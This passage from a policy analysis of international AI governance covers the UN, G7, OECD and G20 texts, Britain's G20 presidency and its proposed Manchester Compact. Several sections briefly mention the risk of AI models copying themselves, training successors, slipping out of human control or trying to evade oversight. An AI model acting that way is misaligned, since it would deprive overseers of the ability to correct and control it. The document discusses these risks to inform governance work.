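The treaty can achieve much of its purpose without the US, whose absence mostly leaves Americans without its protection. It mainly covers how public authorities and companies treat people within a country's own borders, and a government can regulate a welfare office or an employer without US agreement. An American company that sells hiring software in France has to obey EU law even though the US has not ratified the treaty.

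Frontier models are harder to regulate by treaty. A speaker in Geneva said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. A treaty that only European governments have ratified cannot reach a model that a Californian company is still training, and its national security exemption would exclude some of the most worrying uses in any case. The AI Act does more to regulate these models than the treaty that was meant to extend its approach worldwide, because the Act lets the Commission demand access to models sold in Europe.

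The UN panel needs information from American companies more than it needs the US government. The International AI Safety Report has continued without US backing, and the panel could do the same. But the panel cannot demand documents or test results. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, participants at a July forum complained that outsiders see little of how frontier developers manage risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. Because the panel summarises published research, it will also lack this information.

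American companies are more willing than their government to appear at UN events. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched that month. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so joining it is little evidence of whether the companies would accept safety rules.

The Dialogue has the weakest prospects on frontier safety. Participants at the July forum agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances, and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving open models. China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement was signed in July 2026 by 29 countries, none of them Western. Some forum participants thought the organization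 was mostly for show. The UN can still be useful to governments mainly concerned with skills and computing power, even if US involvement remains limited, provided that somebody pays for Guterres's fund.

CERRE recommends that the EU work with "middle powers" such as the UK, Canada and Japan to build an alternative to the American and Chinese models. All three have signed the Framework Convention, so the group already has a legal text to start from. Ratifying it would show whether they are prepared to accept binding rules without the US, though it would not give them influence over American developers.

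In 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to seek "common understandings" on priorities through talks among governments. The General Assembly can then decide, in the session that opens that September, whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel. A majority could override US objections to continuing them, as one did to approve the panel's members, but it could not make the US or companies based there follow what other countries agree.

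## The G7, the OECD and the G20

The G7, the OECD and the G20 normally agree on AI texts by consensus, and these texts have no legal force. In October 2023 the G7 countries, including the United States under Biden, published a safety code for AI developers. In September 2026 the Trump administration hosted a meeting where G20 ministers agreed on a text about innovation and growth that did not mention the dangers of frontier models. As of 6 December the G20's leaders had not published a text, and they are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and wants an agreement in 2027 on human control of AI.

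### How consensus works

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, the UK, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU also takes part. The G20 has 19 countries, including China, India and Brazil, as well as the EU and the African Union. Neither has a permanent staff, so their work depends heavily on the country that holds the presidency that year. The OECD has 38 member countries and a large staff in Paris, and the G7 and G20 often ask it to do their technical work.

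Governments write a G20 leaders' declaration roughly like this:

1. The host country chooses the year's priorities and circulates a draft.
2. The leaders' chief negotiators, known as sherpas, go through the draft at several meetings.
3. Ministers for subjects such as finance and technology agree on their own texts, which the sherpas can use.
4. The leaders adopt the declaration at the summit.

Members don't vote on the text, so a government that dislikes a sentence can hold up the text until the others weaken or delete it. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quotes two unnamed delegates who said that in June the US pressed the sherpas to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender. One accused the Americans of favouring their own interests over those of smaller economies, so these accounts come from the other side of the negotiation.

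The other governments do not always have to give way. At the Hamburg summit in 2017, the leaders noted Trump's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the rest restated their support for it. *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (MLex, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China agreed to only part of a statement by the G20's finance ministers because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and objected to the others adopting a declaration without it, but the leaders who attended adopted one.

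An international text that the US hasn't agreed to is of limited use for frontier AI, since most of the leading developers are American. But when the US does agree to something, other governments can cite it in arguments with later administrations. For example, G20 leaders adopted the G20 AI Principles in Osaka in June 2019, during Trump's first term, and his second administration accepted a reference to them in 2026. The G20 took these principles from ones the OECD had agreed on in May 2019. They call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe, and for the people who build and run them to manage risks throughout a system's life.

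### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and that May started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his AI order, the G7 leaders published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should

- test for risks before release and reduce them;
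- look for flaws and misuse after release;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- share information about risks and incidents with governments and other developers;
- publish their policies for managing risk;
- protect their models against theft and attack;
- help people identify AI-generated content.

The other four actions cover safety research, technical standards, protection for personal data and copyright, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and disease.

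The code names several severe risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The American government therefore agreed in 2023 that developers should examine the last of these risks. Three years later, that risk is close to Britain's main concern for its G20 presidency.

The G7 let each government decide how to apply the code, and the EU, the UK and the US then took different approaches. Japan also invited countries outside the G7 to support the process, and about 50 joined the "Friends Group" set up for this purpose. The Trump administration has made little use of the code, and US diplomats are instructed in Trump's AI Action Plan to oppose vague codes of conduct.

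### What companies report to the OECD

The G7 asked the OECD to find out whether developers were following the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with companies in 2024 and opened the reporting system in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. Developers volunteer to answer, and the OECD puts their answers online. The questions cover seven subjects:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
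2. how it reduces them and protects its systems;
3. what it publishes about its models;
4. who is responsible for AI risk, and how it handles incidents;
5. how it labels AI-generated content;
6. what safety research it pays for;
7. how its work benefits society.

At the launch, thirteen companies promised to take part. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese. The list did not include Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company. Twenty organisations had reported by the time the OECD published its first analysis in September 2025.

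The analysis found that developers' methods for evaluating risk were becoming more sophisticated. Many organisations used adversarial testing, and some used AI tools to study how their models behaved. Large technology companies were generally further ahead, especially on risks to society as a whole. Apart from some of the largest, few organisations had tools such as watermarks to show where content came from.

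These findings come from the companies' own descriptions, which the OECD does not audit. The questionnaire mainly covers procedures, so a company can describe a thorough testing process without revealing that a model did badly in it. The companies that chose to report are also probably more careful than those that did not. The analysis is therefore better evidence of what responsible developers consider normal practice than of how safe their models are.

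The system still has some value because all the companies answer the same questions, which makes their answers easier to compare than the safety frameworks that developers wrote after the Seoul summit. The American companies also reported after Trump had revoked Biden's order, so the change of president did not stop them from taking part. But the OECD can only publish what it receives, while the EU's AI Office can demand more from a developer.

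### The G7 under the second Trump administration

The G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. They agreed on several short statements, including one on "AI for Prosperity", instead of issuing a general communiqué. The AI statement was mostly about spreading the use of AI in government and small businesses and dealing with its demand for energy. Trump left the summit early, but the United States supported the statement.

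This was much the same change of subject as at the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi. Wider membership helps to explain the change at New Delhi, but not in the G7, whose members are all rich allies. The G7 could well have produced a similar text under another US president, although American policy is an obvious possible explanation. Canada chose the agenda, and its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said that month that the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

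The G7 still has a project on AI safety, led by Japan, according to a CEPA article from the summer of 2026. CEPA lists it alongside American testing, the EU's AI Act and the UN's scientific panel, and calls the result "a cacophony rather than solutions". It worries that each government will develop its own tests and companies will have to go through them all. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. A G7 standard would need US approval, so the companies may see little reason to involve six other governments.

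### What the US wanted from the G20

The Trump administration held a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, hosted it. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended, and Elon Musk spoke by video. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official told Reuters beforehand that the US would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety.

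Stan calls the American argument "procedural rather than substantive". If no international body can propose rules, the US does not have to argue against each proposal. The argument was also convenient for an administration that had not settled its own policy. During the meeting, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead while its own officials were divided.

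The G20 has created such a body before. In 2009, during the financial crisis, Gordon Brown hosted the G20 in London and the leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules but can't impose them. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, the board's chair told the G20's finance ministers that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* reports that the ministers supported investment in AI but stressed the need to manage its risks to finance and particular sectors. G20 governments were therefore discussing AI risk through an international body while the US was asking them not to build another.

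### What the ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The ministers agreed on the G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* and *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which gives four pages of policy advice. A third text, the G20's *AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), covers training and skills. Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed and that it had taken an enormous amount of work (IANS (2026)). His count is inexact, because the G20 has 19 countries and two regional organisations. Trump had also said in 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the American meetings, and a host can make consensus easier by choosing who attends.

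As the US asked, none of the texts creates a body to oversee AI, but the ministers did not rule out creating one. The table shows how they dealt with the main subjects.

| Subject | Wording that suits the Trump administration | Wording that suits the EU, the UK or others |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Members should "preserve national sovereignty" | They can still take part in "international discussions" |
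| New regulation | Only for gaps that existing law can't fill | "Risk-based approaches" to deployment |
| Earlier agreements | No mention of the G7 code or the AI summits | A reference to the G20 AI Principles |
| Standards | "Voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led" | International standards, and better ways to measure AI |
| Rights | No mention of human rights | "Fundamental freedoms", privacy and data protection |
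| Copyright | "Limitations and exceptions" | "Prior and express consent" and fair payment |
| Choosing AI models | Consumers decide through free competition | Models should be "secure and trustworthy" |

The drafts are not public, so any account of which government insisted on which words is a guess. Some of the wording in the right-hand column may have met little opposition. For example, the Trump administration had no strong reason to oppose the G20 AI Principles, which Trump himself had accepted.

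The Carolina Principles are closer to British policy than to the AI Act. Under the principles, governments should first apply their existing rules for each sector, use the expertise of existing regulators and write new rules only where those fall short. The UK's white paper made almost the same argument in 2023. The EU could reply that the AI Act does fill gaps, and phrases such as "where appropriate" and "where possible" give it wide discretion. The texts do not require the EU to change the Act.

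American officials may find the passages on trade more useful. The ministers want to identify and remove unnecessary barriers to market access, including some rules on where companies store data. They also agreed that technical standards and regulations should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The United States could quote this in its disputes over European digital rules, although the EU would say its rules are necessary.

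G20 ministers advised governments to limit new rules to new problems and to update old rules that no longer fit. They did not call for the repeal of laws such as the AI Act, so the Jiji Press headline *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* slightly overstates their position.

The texts deal mostly with the use of AI and very little with its development. The ministers supported risk-based approaches to deploying technology, but did not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities, loss of human control or government testing before release. These omissions are surprising for the US, which had been inviting developers since June to let it test their models for cyber risks. The administration evidently regards such testing as a matter for national security officials.

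Earlier G20 ministers had gone further on safety and rights. In Brazil in September 2024, the digital ministers of the G20 (2024) reaffirmed the importance of safety and of a digital economy that protects human rights. The Biden administration took part in that meeting, so the change of US government probably explains much of the difference. Brazil's priorities explain some of it, because the host writes the first draft.

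### What the Miami summit could change

Delegates told Patrick in June that the US wanted the leaders' declaration to focus on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". AI was not on their list, but the sherpas could easily have added a paragraph from the September texts since then.

A paragraph on AI in the leaders' declaration would mainly affect what Britain does next. If the leaders repeat the sentence on national sovereignty, the US could cite it against any plan for international oversight. Britain could answer that the same sentence allows international discussions. If the declaration leaves AI out, Britain would be freer to set its own terms but would have no instruction from the leaders to work on the subject.

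### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Britain's plan for 2027 relies partly on a four-page letter that De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's director and research director, sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Downing Street published it the next day, while Burnham was answering questions from senior MPs.

The letter is about AI doing a growing share of the work of building new AI. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the letter's statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring a model always behaves as its developers intend. AISI also thinks current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. The concern is that if each generation of models helps build the next, a fault that developers miss could carry over into more capable systems, with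 fewer people able to find it.

As evidence that this has started, AISI used figures from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. This shows that developers rely heavily on AI for research. But the figure measures money, not results, and people could still be making all the important decisions, so it does not show that AI can improve itself without them.

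Burnham took the warning seriously. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the days before the hearing, he had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, and he planned to speak to Altman too.

### The four guardrails of the Manchester Compact

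Burnham wants the G20 to agree on what he calls the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office describes four "guardrails", which the table compares with existing rules.

| Guardrail | Closest existing rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice assess the risk of losing control | No agreed test or limit |
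| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | The AI Act and California's SB 53 | No general duty in US federal or British law |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | The AI Office can evaluate models on the EU market | American and British testers need the developer's agreement |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Some duties to protect models against theft | Anybody can download an open model |

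The guardrails on incidents and independent checks are the most specific, and a government could put both into law fairly quickly. The guardrail on human control is the most important but the hardest to carry out, because AISI believes nobody knows how to guarantee it. A government could agree to the principle without knowing what a developer would have to do differently.

The last guardrail combines a broad hope with the difficult practical problem of keeping powerful AI from criminals. That may mean restricting open models, which the White House's testing framework leaves out and which Chinese companies in particular publish. If Britain interprets this guardrail strictly, China will find it hard to accept, but a loose interpretation would do little about the models criminals can get most easily.

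Britain has promised that before the Miami summit AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion. It has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, but it has not proposed a new international body. According to a Politico analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos (2026), Britain's first task at the G20 will be to get agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI.

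Standards are probably the part of the plan with the best chance of American support. The Carolina Principles already favour international standards, the September statement encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", and the US has stayed in the Network, which works on how to measure AI. A common method for testing whether a model tries to evade oversight would fit that work. Governments could agree on the method without agreeing on what to do with a model that fails, but Britain would then still have no agreement on stopping a dangerous release.

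CEPA argues in an article that such standards should come from AISI, partly because leading developers trust it. The article's author was a public policy fellow funded by Google, one of the companies that AISI tests, but she points out that the institute does not cover every kind of risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told her he doubted that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

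### Can Britain be an "honest broker"?

Burnham first set out his plan in September, before the UN General Assembly. He told reporters that Britain's relationships with the EU, the US and China, together with AISI's expertise, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He did not want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach. Trump has acknowledged some AI risks but called warnings about human extinction a "HOAX".

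Britain's claim to be a broker is strongest between the US and the EU, because it has no AI Act to defend, tests models with the Americans and shares much of the EU's concern about frontier risks. Bradley described the partnership with the US as "very robust" and based on the two countries' close intelligence ties. But in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI for a time, which suggests that the partnership is less robust than he thought.

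China has less reason to see Britain as neutral. Britain belongs to the US-led Pax Silica, and AISI and American testers jointly assessed a Chinese model's hacking skills. But China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's invitation in 2023, when the two countries were hardly closer than they are now. Bradley could imagine Britain warning China about a catastrophic danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.

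Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both the US and China to take part. Companies in those two countries build most of the leading models, so an agreement without the two governments would leave most of those models uncovered. Each country would also find it hard to sign without the other. American developers already argue that strict rules would help their Chinese competitors, and China is unlikely to accept limits that its main rival has refused.

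Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had made an easier recommendation two months earlier, that Britain help other middle powers cooperate, since more of them now see the need for it. The two proposals are compatible if a group of willing countries prepares standards that the US and China join later. They conflict if the group becomes a substitute for US and Chinese participation, because an agreement among countries with few frontier developers would be easy to celebrate in November 2027 but would change little.

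Neither the US nor the EU is publicly known to have endorsed the Manchester Compact. The US has reservations, according to the Politico analysis, and Trump had told the UN in September that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. The EU should find the plan easier to accept, since the AI Act and the Code of Practice already cover much of it. But the Commission might worry that a G20 standard would be weaker than the EU's own rules, and that American companies could cite it to argue against those rules.

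Trump will still be president when the leaders meet in November 2027, so Britain can't avoid the problem by waiting. It has roughly these choices:

- It can seek a text that everybody accepts, which would probably be voluntary and concentrate on technical standards.
- It can keep the stronger guardrails and record American or Chinese objections, as the G20 did with the US over climate change in 2017.
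- It can take the guardrails out of the G20 and agree on them with whichever countries are willing.

Politico compares Burnham's ambition to what Brown achieved in 2009, when a financial crisis had already hit every member and the American president wanted an agreement. But Burnham is relying on a warning about something that may happen, and AISI itself is highly uncertain about it. A weak text with American support might still be worth having, as the 2019 principles were, because a later US government could build on it.
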